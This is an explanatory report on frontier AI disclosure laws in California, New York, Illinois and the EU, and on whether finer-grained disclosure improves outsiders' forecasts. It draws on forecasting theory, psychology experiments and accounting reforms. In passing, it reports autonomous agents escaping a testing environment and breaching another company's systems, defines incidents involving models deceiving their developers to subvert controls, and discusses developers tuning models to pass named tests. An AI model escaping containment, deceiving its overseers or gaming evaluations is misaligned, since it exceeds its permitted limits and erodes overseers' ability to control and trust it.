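# Does more detailed mandatory disclosure by AI developers help outsiders forecast frontier AI risks?

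## What AI developers must disclose and what outsiders try to forecast

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to disclose some facts about their safety practices, tests and accidents. California enacted the first such American law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act. Under the American laws, a company qualifies as a "frontier developer" based on the amount of computation it uses to train a model. The heavier duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

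Some readers use these disclosures to forecast what models will be able to do in a year or two, how often things will go wrong, and how likely a disaster is. An outsider is anyone who makes such forecasts without access to a developer's internal information. Nearly all researchers, journalists and investors are outsiders, and so are most officials.

No one has directly tested whether outsiders would forecast better if the law made developers report in finer detail. A direct test would give one group of forecasters the disclosures that developers make now and a matched group a more detailed version, ask both the same questions, and compare their accuracy once the outcomes were known. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect and comes from sources such as experiments on forecasters in other fields, reforms that forced companies to break down their financial accounts, and the short record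 of AI disclosure.

### What "finer detail" means

Granularity is how finely a disclosure divides up its subject. It has four dimensions, and a document can be fine-grained on one and coarse on the rest.

One dimension of detail is disaggregation, which means reporting the parts of a total separately. A developer could publish the total computation it used last year, or it could give separate figures for training new models, running research experiments and serving customers. Another dimension is specificity, the extent to which a text names particular things, amounts and dates. For example, a developer could name its cyber risk test and give the model's score instead of saying only "We test for cyber risk." Disclosures also differ in frequency, since a developer may report once a year or every quarter, and in the unit of reporting, since it may describe its safety practice across the whole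 company or model by model.

A rule can require frequent reports without making them specific. If developers had to report quarterly but could choose the wording, they might submit the same vague paragraph each time. Forecasters could learn considerably more, with less paperwork, from a rule that required one specific report per model.

### The reasoning behind the American laws

The state laws share a rationale set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel convened by California's governor. The report's motto was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out its law, describes the underlying problem as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting for proof may leave society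 exposed. California trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and it empowers government bodies to check the claims, so the law is partly a way to generate evidence. John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that moves faster than prescriptive rules can.

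Under this plan, government does the checking, and better forecasting by the public is at most a by-product. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of California's Senate Bill 53 in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, opens with the legislature's findings. These do refer to giving "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. They mention forecasting in connection with wildfires.

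California's legislature also did not settle how much detail it wanted. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices the state still has to make.

### Compute, evaluations and incidents in the statutes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. All three states apply their laws to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is a "large frontier developer" with extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York adopted these thresholds only in the amendments that finalized its law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

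All three statutes use compute to decide which developers must report, but none requires developers to disclose how much they used. When a frontier developer releases a new model in California, it must publish a transparency report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A reader could know all of this without knowing even roughly how much compute went into the model. The omission also creates a problem for the state, because SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the thresholds every year and to prefer definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. Outsiders can't easily verify whether a model meets a compute threshold if developers don't have to publish the figure.

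The laws require more disclosure about evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In its transparency report, a large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

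By contrast, the statutes do not define "summary". They do not name any tests or require scores, sample sizes or error margins, so a developer that publishes forty pages of results and one that publishes a few sentences may both comply. California's legislature found that not all developers' voluntary reporting was "consistent and sufficient", but its law makes summaries mandatory without making them uniform.

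The large developers must also publish their safety framework, which describes how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). They must review it yearly and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. California and Illinois require a framework that "describes how" the developer handles these matters, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer does so. No one can yet tell whether adding "in detail" will change what companies write, since the New York law takes effect only on January 1, 2027.

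The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a different requirement, that summaries of risk assessments be machine-readable. This makes it easier to compare developers and to track one developer across releases, which is much of what a forecaster does, but it gives forecasters no new facts.

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. It is one of four things: unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to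 report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have reason to believe one has occurred. In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The report can be brief. It needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in the three states also cover whether the event arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The definition of a qualifying event can exclude serious ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe how autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.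 California's law did not require a report because the breach did not meet its narrow definition. Outsiders learned about the breach through other channels, including an external investigation in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers worked through seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

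The European rules start at a lower compute threshold than the American ones and direct detailed disclosures to a regulator. The AI Act's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories keep standard documentation for each model, including its training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a safety report with detailed evaluation results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days depending on the harm,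 with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and the longest for serious injury to health, property or the environment. They publish a summary of their safety framework and the safety report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
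| Compute figure | Not required | Not required | Not required | To the AI Office on request |
| Evaluation results | Public summary at release | Public summary at release | Public summary, machine-readable | Full report to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Incident reports | To the state within 15 days | To the state within 72 hours | To the state within 72 hours | To the authorities within 2 to 15 days |
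| Public incident data | Anonymized yearly report from 2027 | Anonymized yearly report from 2028 | Anonymized yearly report from 2029 | None required |
| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |

In the three states, a developer that redacts a document must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The trade-secret exception is the most likely to hide details a forecaster would want, and companies' reasons for invoking it deserve separate examination.

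### Audits and pending legislation

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act, and post the auditor's report on its website, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

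New York's legislature initially passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

An audit of this kind tells outsiders less about risk than they might expect. The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, where it deviated, how good its internal controls are, and what method the audit followed. This information helps readers decide how far to believe the developer's published summaries. The act does not require the auditor to publish a model's scores or estimate the probability of an accident.

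California took a lighter approach in 2026 with two laws on auditing. Senate Bill 813, which takes effect on January 1, creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, but participation is voluntary, as its sponsor's office explains in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The voluntary scheme compels no new disclosure, but it may supply the assessors that a later mandate would need.

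At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. The bill would set national standards for model cards (the documents that describe a model at release), risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that grow with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the plan for outside reviews. The bill is not law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer but none had reached the floor by September 17.

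New York could require more detailed disclosure without a new statute. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may write rules, and it expressly allows that office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including information about what follows a critical safety incident. The choice between reporting and publication matters to outsiders because they may not see what developers report only to the office.

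### Who gets to read it

Across all four regimes, the most revealing information tends to go to a regulator rather than the public. In the three states, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. So are assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, which large developers must summarize for the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the most frequent disclosure the American laws require and perhaps the most useful for forecasting, because a developer may use a model internally well before selling access to it. Within government, California and Illinois limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and New York limits it to authorized personnel. In Europe, compute figures and full evaluation reports also go to the regulator. *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect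 States?*, a commentary from the University of California, Davis, notes that the AI Act does not require public disclosure of security protocols, whereas California does.

The public will get much less detail than developers give the state. Starting on January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the information must be "anonymized and aggregated" and exclude anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer's report names the model and the date, while the public version omits the developer's name and combines the incidents. Because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, there may be only a few to combine. Even a breakdown by type could then identify the company, so the office would have reason to publish still less. Officials may share individual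 reports with legislatures and other government bodies, but that does not give the public access to them.

A more detailed mandate may give outsiders no new information. Suppose California required developers to report compute by activity every quarter, with a named test and score for each risk, but kept the filings confidential. The filings would be broken into more components, more frequent and more specific, but a university researcher who couldn't see them would forecast no better. Such a rule might help the officials who read the filings, and might help the public indirectly if those officials issued better warnings, but neither benefit is an improvement in outsiders' forecasting.

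The public documents are also more detailed on some of the four dimensions than on others. The unit of reporting is fairly fine, because developers publish a transparency report for each model, and the timing depends on how often they release models. The documents give less detail on components, since no American statute requires developers to disclose compute, and developers decide how specific to be.

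### What outsiders forecast, and how to score them

Outsiders' forecasts fall roughly into three groups. Capability forecasts concern what models will be able to do by a given date, such as whether any model will score above 90% on a particular test before January 2028. Incident forecasts concern how often incidents will occur, such as how many critical safety incidents developers will report to California in a given year. Catastrophe forecasts give the probability of a very harmful event, such as one causing the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage specified in the state laws, or something much worse.

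The natural measure of a numerical forecast's accuracy is forecast error, the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If someone forecasts 12 incidents in a year and nine occur, the error is three. In accounting research, which supplies much of the evidence on detailed disclosure, the error is usually given as a percentage of the share price so that companies of different sizes can be compared. If an analyst predicts earnings of $2.10 a share, the company earns $2.00, and the share price is $50, the error is 10 cents divided by $50, or 0.2%.

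When the answer is yes or no, a forecaster gives a probability, and the usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the outcome from the forecast, square the difference, and take the mean over all the questions. In symbols, with forecasts f and outcomes o on N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

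Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 0.8 to an event that happened and 0.3 to one that did not. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their average, (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Because the differences are squared, forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A fall in the score is therefore decent evidence that forecasters know more, provided the questions stay the same. This condition matters when comparing disclosure regimes, because easier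 questions lower scores regardless of what developers publish.

Disclosure can also provide the outcomes needed to score forecasts. A forecast of the number of incidents reported in California can be scored only if the state's yearly report includes a count, and the statute calls for aggregated information without specifying one. Scoring a capability forecast requires someone to publish the test result. Details disclosed too late to improve a forecast may still be worth having, because they let people find out which forecasters and methods were right.

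Catastrophe forecasts can hardly be scored. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 5%, and ten years pass without one. The first has a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second 0.0025, so the first looks better. But if the true chance were 5% a year, ten years would still pass without a catastrophe about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the forecaster whose estimate was five times too low would then score better. If the true chance were 1%, the probability of such a decade would be about 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe favours the lower estimate by odds of only about three to two. A catastrophe would distinguish the forecasts more clearly, but nobody wants one to happen, and the worst might leave no one alive to compare them. A good warning can also look wrong in hindsight if it leads a developer to add a safeguard that prevents the harm.

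Any measured gain from more detailed disclosure will therefore have to come from forecasts of capabilities and incidents. These forecasts inform estimates of the risk of catastrophe, since someone who misjudges what next year's models can do will probably misjudge the danger too. It is unknown how much making these forecasts more accurate would improve those estimates.

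## Theory and experiments on whether more detail improves forecasts

The theoretical case for finer disclosure starts from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. It compares signals, meaning observations that bear on some unknown fact. Signal X is at least as fine as signal Y if anyone who has X could produce Y from it by adding figures together, rounding them or scrambling them at random. Blackwell proved that a person who reasons correctly then does at least as well on average with X as with Y, whatever decision they face. A breakdown of a company's total is a finer signal than the total itself, because readers can add up the parts but can't recover them from the total.

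The Brier score, where lower is better, can be used to calculate a forecaster's gain. Suppose a developer's summary leaves a 50% chance that the developer will report an incident next year. The best forecast is 0.5, with an expected score of 0.25. Suppose also that a more detailed report would move the chance to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. In both cases, a forecaster who states the new figure has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the details turn out to be irrelevant, the forecaster stays at 0.5 and the expected score stays at 0.25. The theorem concerns averages, though, so a forecaster who reads the detailed report can still score worse in a given year. A forecaster who moves to 0.8 and then sees a year without incidents scores 0.64, while someone who read only the summary and said 0.5 scores 0.25.

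Blackwell's ranking does not cover every pair of disclosure rules. One rule might require a developer's total compute every quarter, and another a breakdown by activity once a year. No one can derive either report from the other, so which is more useful depends on the question. Verrecchia (1982), in *The Use of Mathematical Models in Financial Accounting*, credits this point to the accounting scholar Joel Demski, who argued in 1973 that no set of standards will always rank the alternatives correctly for every user. Verrecchia replied that a company can publish both versions, just as it can report its inventory under two valuation methods. The limits then come from the cost of producing the data, the risk of overloading readers, and competition among users.

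The theorem requires that the forecaster know how reliable each figure is, update on it correctly, and be able to read or ignore the extra material without spending time or effort. The developer and everyone else who supplies the forecaster with information must also behave the same way under either rule. Misjudging reliability alone can reverse the result. Suppose the detailed report justifies moving the chance of an incident from 50% only to 60% or 40%, but the forecaster treats it as nearly conclusive and says 95% or 5%. The expected score is then 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.36, worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the report.

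### Errors in the breakdown

A hypothetical developer divides its compute between training new models and serving customers. Compute for training doubles every year, from 20 units to 40 to 80, while compute for serving customers stays at 80, so the total goes from 100 to 120 to 160. At the end of the second year, an outsider forecasts the third by assuming that each growth rate they can see will continue.

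| What the outsider sees | Year 1 | Year 2 | Forecast for year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 100 | 120 | 144 |
| Correct breakdown | A 20, B 80 | A 40, B 80 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Breakdown with 10 units of B booked under A | A 20, B 80 | A 50, B 70 | 125 + 61 = 186 |

The total grew by 20%, so an outsider who sees only the total forecasts 144, which is 16 too low. An outsider who also sees the correct breakdown forecasts the right figure, 160. The first forecast is too low because the fast-growing activity makes up a larger share of the total each year, so the total's growth rate rises.

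If the company books 10 units of B under A in the second year, the total is still 120, but A appears to have grown by 150% and B appears to have shrunk by an eighth. Extrapolating those rates gives 186, which is 26 too high. The bookkeeping errors cancel in the second-year total but not in the forecast, because the resulting overestimate of A is larger than the underestimate of B.

In this example, the parts give a worse forecast than the total once the company books about 6.6 units of B under A, which is only 5.5% of that year's compute. If the company instead books 10 units of A under B, the parts give 146, which is still slightly better than the total's 144. If both activities had grown by 20%, a correct breakdown would have given the same forecast as the total.

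This is consistent with Blackwell, because a forecaster who knew that the company's categories were unreliable could add the parts back together and say 144. But the breakdown could mislead someone who trusts it, which would be an easy mistake with AI compute because the boundaries between categories are unclear. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer runs a model many times to generate attempts at a task and then trains it on the results. One company could reasonably count the generation step as training while another counts it as ordinary use of the model.

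### How developers respond to a finer rule

Blackwell's theorem treats the signal as fixed, but developers may change what they do once they have to publish a figure. *The Real Costs of Disclosure* (2013) models a manager who has "hard" information, which the company can publish, and "soft" information, which it can't. When the company publishes more hard information, investors know more and the company can raise money more cheaply, but the manager also has a reason to improve the hard figures at the expense of the soft information, for instance by cutting investment.

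Evaluations could lead to the same behaviour. If a law required every developer to publish its score on one named cyber test, developers might adjust their models and safeguards to that test and give less attention to dangers that lack a good test. Scores would then improve faster than safety, and an outsider who had learned from earlier models how scores relate to harm would underestimate the risk, even though the disclosure was more specific. Companies also have some freedom in how they define categories, and a company worried about helping its rivals may define them in ways that reveal little.

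This objection is strongest for details that a developer can easily improve without changing the underlying risk, such as test results, which it could improve by coaching the model. The developer would find it harder to change the amount of compute it used for a finished training run, although it could still misreport the figure or classify it favourably.

### Public disclosure and private research

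Outsiders also learn from each other's work, and mandatory disclosure can change how much of it they do. *Information Acquisition in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy* (Verrecchia, 1982) models traders who pay for their own research and also learn from the market price, which reveals part of what other traders have found.

Verrecchia's survey of accounting models uses two farmers who trade claims on a winter potato crop to illustrate how prices spread knowledge. Each starts with a belief of precision 1 (precision is the inverse of variance, so higher is better) and takes a temperature reading of precision 1. Each ends up with a precision of 2 if random fluctuations in supply make the price uninformative, but 3 if the price has no such noise, as though each had also seen the other's reading.

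AI forecasters mostly have no market price to learn from, but they can learn from published estimates in a similar way. A research group that estimates a developer's compute from outside helps everyone who reads its estimate. Suppose a researcher's forecast starts with a precision of 1, and an expensive study would add another 1. A new mandatory disclosure then adds 0.5. If the researcher decides that the study is no longer worth the money, the forecast's precision falls from 2 to 1.5. The researcher may be happy with this because it saves the cost of the study, but anyone who would have used the results also ends up with a worse forecast.

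Economists have mostly asked whether such substitution makes investors better off, which is a separate question from accuracy. In a 1985 model of corporate disclosure, Douglas Diamond found that a company can benefit all its shareholders by releasing information, partly because they no longer each pay to discover the same thing. That is a good argument for disclosure, but shareholders can save this money even if no forecast improves. In his survey, Verrecchia draws a more cautious lesson from the work of Nicholas Gonedes, who argued in 1980 that no one can judge a disclosure rule without knowing how it affects private research.

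Disclosure can also make private research more productive. *Public Disclosures and Information Asymmetries* presents a model in which informed traders combine public facts with what they already know to form a "mosaic". This makes their private information more precise, and prices reflect more of it. Something similar could easily happen with AI. If a developer published a compute figure, outsiders would no longer need to estimate it, but a researcher could combine it with test scores to study how efficiently the developer turns compute into capability.

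Who receives the information affects this balance. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad find in their model that giving information only to sophisticated investors may make prices more informative than publishing it would, because exclusive access makes expertise more valuable and so encourages investors to acquire it. This offers some support for giving detailed filings to vetted researchers before, or instead of, the public. But traders reveal some of what they know whenever they trade, while researchers under confidentiality agreements may reveal nothing, so the argument carries over to AI only if those researchers publish forecasts.

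### When everyone follows the same public figure

People can also give a public figure too much weight because they know that everyone else has seen it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to be right and also want to stay close to what others do. The second motive has a weight r between 0 and 1. Each person sees a public signal y with precision α and a private signal x with precision β. Someone who cared only about being right would combine them in proportion to their precision:

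(αy + βx) / (α + β)

In equilibrium, people instead choose

(αy + β(1 − r)x) / (α + β(1 − r))

The factor 1 − r shrinks the weight on private knowledge. Everyone leans toward the public signal, even if they are all rational, because it is the best guide to what everyone else will do. Any error in that signal then affects the whole group.

The effect can be large. Suppose private signals have a precision of 1 and r is 0.8, which represents a strong wish to conform. With no public signal, the expected squared error is 1. If someone publishes a poor signal with a precision of 0.1, an accurate forecaster should give it a weight of 9%. People in the model give it a weight of one third, and their expected squared error rises to 1.56. Their error falls below 1 only when the public signal's precision exceeds 0.6. At a precision of 1, the error is 0.72.

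These numbers come from a setting chosen to show harm. In this model, a more precise public signal always helps when people have no private information. When they have some, making an existing public signal slightly more precise increases errors only if r is above one half and the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private ones. In a reply to the original paper, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2005) argued that the model favours transparency.

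In AI forecasting, the problem depends largely on what forecasters want. Someone who cares only about a Brier score has no reason to copy others, so r is zero and the problem disappears. A commentator or an official may be more reluctant to stand alone with an alarming estimate, and could repeat a developer's published figure because it feels safe, especially if it looks precise. Morris and Shin also mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that noise in the monthly numbers was making financial markets too volatile, which bears on how often companies should report.

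### Experiments on the amount of information

Psychologists have tested the assumption that people can use or ignore extra detail without any downside. In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to finance researchers, Slovic described an experiment with eight expert horse-race handicappers. He gave them a list of 88 variables from racing charts, such as a horse's recent results, and asked which 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most want. They then judged races with each amount of information. Richards Heuer, who wrote about intelligence analysis, adds in a chapter excerpted in *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012) that the handicappers predicted 40 past races four times each and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

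On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five variables as with 40, but they were more confident with 40. Individual results varied. According to the extract from the talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), three of the eight became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate, and three stayed about the same. The handicappers also became less consistent with more variables, changing their rankings more when they judged the same race a second time.

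Eight people are too few to conclude much about handicappers in general. The design also made extra information look less valuable than it might be elsewhere, because the handicappers chose their favourite five variables first and had therefore already judged everything they received later to be less important. The experiment is good evidence that extra information has diminishing returns, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone gets a fact they have been missing.

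In all three studies in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008), people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one of the studies, in which people who knew college football well predicted the winners of games without seeing the teams' names. They began with six measures of each team's performance and received six more at a time until they had 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, while their average confidence rose from 68% to 79%.

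Accuracy improved in this study, but the participants' overconfidence cancelled the benefit. In a rough calculation, someone who states the same confidence c for every game and is right a proportion p of the time has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This gives 0.233 + 0.003 = 0.236 with six measures and 0.221 + 0.014, again about 0.236, with 30. If confidence had stayed at 68%, the extra information would have lowered the score to 0.221. These are not the participants' actual scores, because their confidence varied from game to game.

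Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not take into account the mental limits that keep them from using additional information well. The psychologist Art Markman, writing in The Health Care Blog, adds that a larger body of mixed evidence gives people more freedom to pick the parts that fit their story. A forecaster could do the same with a forty-page evaluation report that contains both reassuring and worrying results.

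Some details make predictions worse. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the teams' names earned less in a betting experiment than fans who didn't, yet believed the names helped them. Knowing which AI company is involved may similarly bias outsiders' forecasts. California's plan to leave developers' names out of its public incident report would remove that bias, but it would also prevent readers from taking a developer's record into account.

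The level of detail in the question matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* describes research by Kwanho Suk and colleagues, who combined laboratory data with 1.9 billion real bets. People were worse at predicting whether a team would win, lose or tie when they bet on the exact score than when they bet on the outcome directly. People who choose to bet on exact scores may differ from other bettors, so the real bets alone would not show that the type of bet caused the difference. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about building an incident forecast from a dozen separate guesses, since a forecaster can make mistakes in each one.

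### Forecasters with training and feedback

Results from a much larger group of forecasters are more encouraging. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. A US intelligence research agency supplied the questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. Forecasters could update their answers at any time, and most spent several hours a week on research.

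Moore and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training in probability or none. Overall, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time. Their accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate as each question's closing date approached.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
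|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Working in a team mainly made people more accurate, while training mainly made them less overconfident. A forecaster who learned to be less overconfident could keep the gain that the football fans lost. Everyone in the tournament also received Brier scores and saw rankings, so they had regular evidence of their own mistakes. Even so, people said they were certain in 7.8% of the forecasts, and those predictions came true only 84% of the time.

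The tournament did not directly test disclosure, because the researchers did not vary how much information people received. Forecasters could learn more as time passed, but many questions also get easier simply because the deadline is closer. For example, if an event has not happened by the day before its deadline, it probably won't happen in time. Still, the results count against the idea that people inevitably become more overconfident as they learn more. Moore and colleagues cite a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which psychologists became more confident in their diagnoses as they read more about patients' lives, without a matching gain in accuracy. Unlike those psychologists, the tournament forecasters could seek out information for themselves and learn from their scores.

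### Specific wording and willingness to invest

Accounting researchers have run experiments that seem more similar to AI disclosure because they vary how specifically a company describes its risks. But they measure how readers feel about investing, which may have little to do with how accurately those readers forecast.

Miao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fruitless effort?*, gave nonprofessional investors a specific account of how a company managed its risks, a generic account, or none. The specific account led investors to judge the investment more favourably than no account did, while the generic one made almost no difference. A second experiment indicated that the specific account's greater length did not cause the effect.

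*How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which specific wording made people more willing to invest when a company described the causes of a risk, because the risk felt more knowable, but less willing when the company described the consequences.

Both studies suggest that readers respond to specific wording, so a rule that requires it could change outsiders' beliefs, but it might not make them more accurate. Suppose two AI developers face the same danger of losing control of a model. One explains in detail how this could happen, and the other explains in detail what damage it could do. Readers might be reassured by the first explanation and alarmed by the second. A developer that understood this could comply fully with a specificity rule and still choose whether to reassure or alarm readers.

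Researchers could measure accuracy with a small change to these experiments. They could take old disclosures from companies whose later records are public, prepare a specific and a generic version of each, and ask readers for the probability that the company had a given type of accident in the following year. They could then calculate a Brier score for each forecast. A shift in willingness to invest can't be scored this way, because neither a more nor a less favourable judgment is correct in itself.

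### From the laboratory to expert teams and AI tools

The handicappers and football fans worked with tidy, preselected numbers, many of which overlapped. Thirty measures of a football team's season describe the same few games. Outsiders who forecast AI often have too little information, and may lack even a rough figure for a model's training compute. Collins notes in *Additional information* that more information can improve a decision if it contains the cues that someone needs. The first reliable compute figure could help an AI forecaster far more than the thirtieth statistic helps a football fan.

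Expert teams can also divide the work. One member might check how a developer defines its categories while another builds a statistical model and a third looks for reasons to distrust both. They have weeks to do this, and they can return to the same developer's reports year after year and learn which figures are reliable. Blackwell's theorem requires that kind of knowledge, but people have little chance to develop it in a short laboratory task. Securities analysts are a closer comparison because they follow the same companies for years and use their actual filings.

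AI tools weaken the objection about the attention that detail requires more than they weaken the other objections. A capable AI system can read every filing, convert the figures to common units and test different extrapolations against past data in minutes. It can also apply one rule to every case, which may reduce the inconsistency that Slovic observed. But it can't tell from the published figures alone that a company has booked 10 units under the wrong activity, so it would be as likely as a person to produce the mistaken forecast of 186. And if most outsiders rely on the same few AI systems, they may misread a disclosure in the same way. Averaging their forecasts would then correct fewer errors than averaging independent forecasts.

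## Forecast accuracy after segment-reporting reforms

Accounting offers the closest thing to a field test of more detailed disclosure. In 1997 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting rules for American companies, issued SFAS 131, a standard that made many companies break down their results in more detail. Securities analysts forecast those companies' earnings before and after the change, so researchers could compare the forecasts with the earnings the companies later reported and calculate whether accuracy improved.

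SFAS 131 governs segment reporting, the publication of results for each line of business. Its predecessor, SFAS 14, issued in 1976, required companies to divide their results by industry, but defined "industry" so loosely that a diversified company could report everything it did as one segment. SFAS 131 introduced the "management approach", under which a company reports the same divisions that its top managers use to judge performance. IBM, for example, had reported one industry segment under the old standard and reported seven segments under the new one.

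In exchange, the FASB gave up some standardization. SFAS 14 had defined segment profit and required companies to measure it under normal accounting rules. SFAS 131 lets a company report whatever profit measure its managers use internally, so two companies in the same industry may divide their businesses differently and calculate profit differently. One of the board's seven members voted against SFAS 131 mainly for this reason. Any effect of the reform on forecasts therefore combines the benefit of more detail with the drawback of less comparable figures.

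The reform resembles a natural experiment because it applied to all listed companies at about the same time, whether or not they wanted to reveal more, but changed only some companies' reports. Researchers can compare forecasts for companies whose reported segments changed with forecasts for those whose segments stayed the same. However, companies were not assigned to these groups at random. Those whose segments changed were mostly diversified businesses that had been reporting little, and their earnings might have become easier or harder to predict for other reasons.

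### Two versions of the same year

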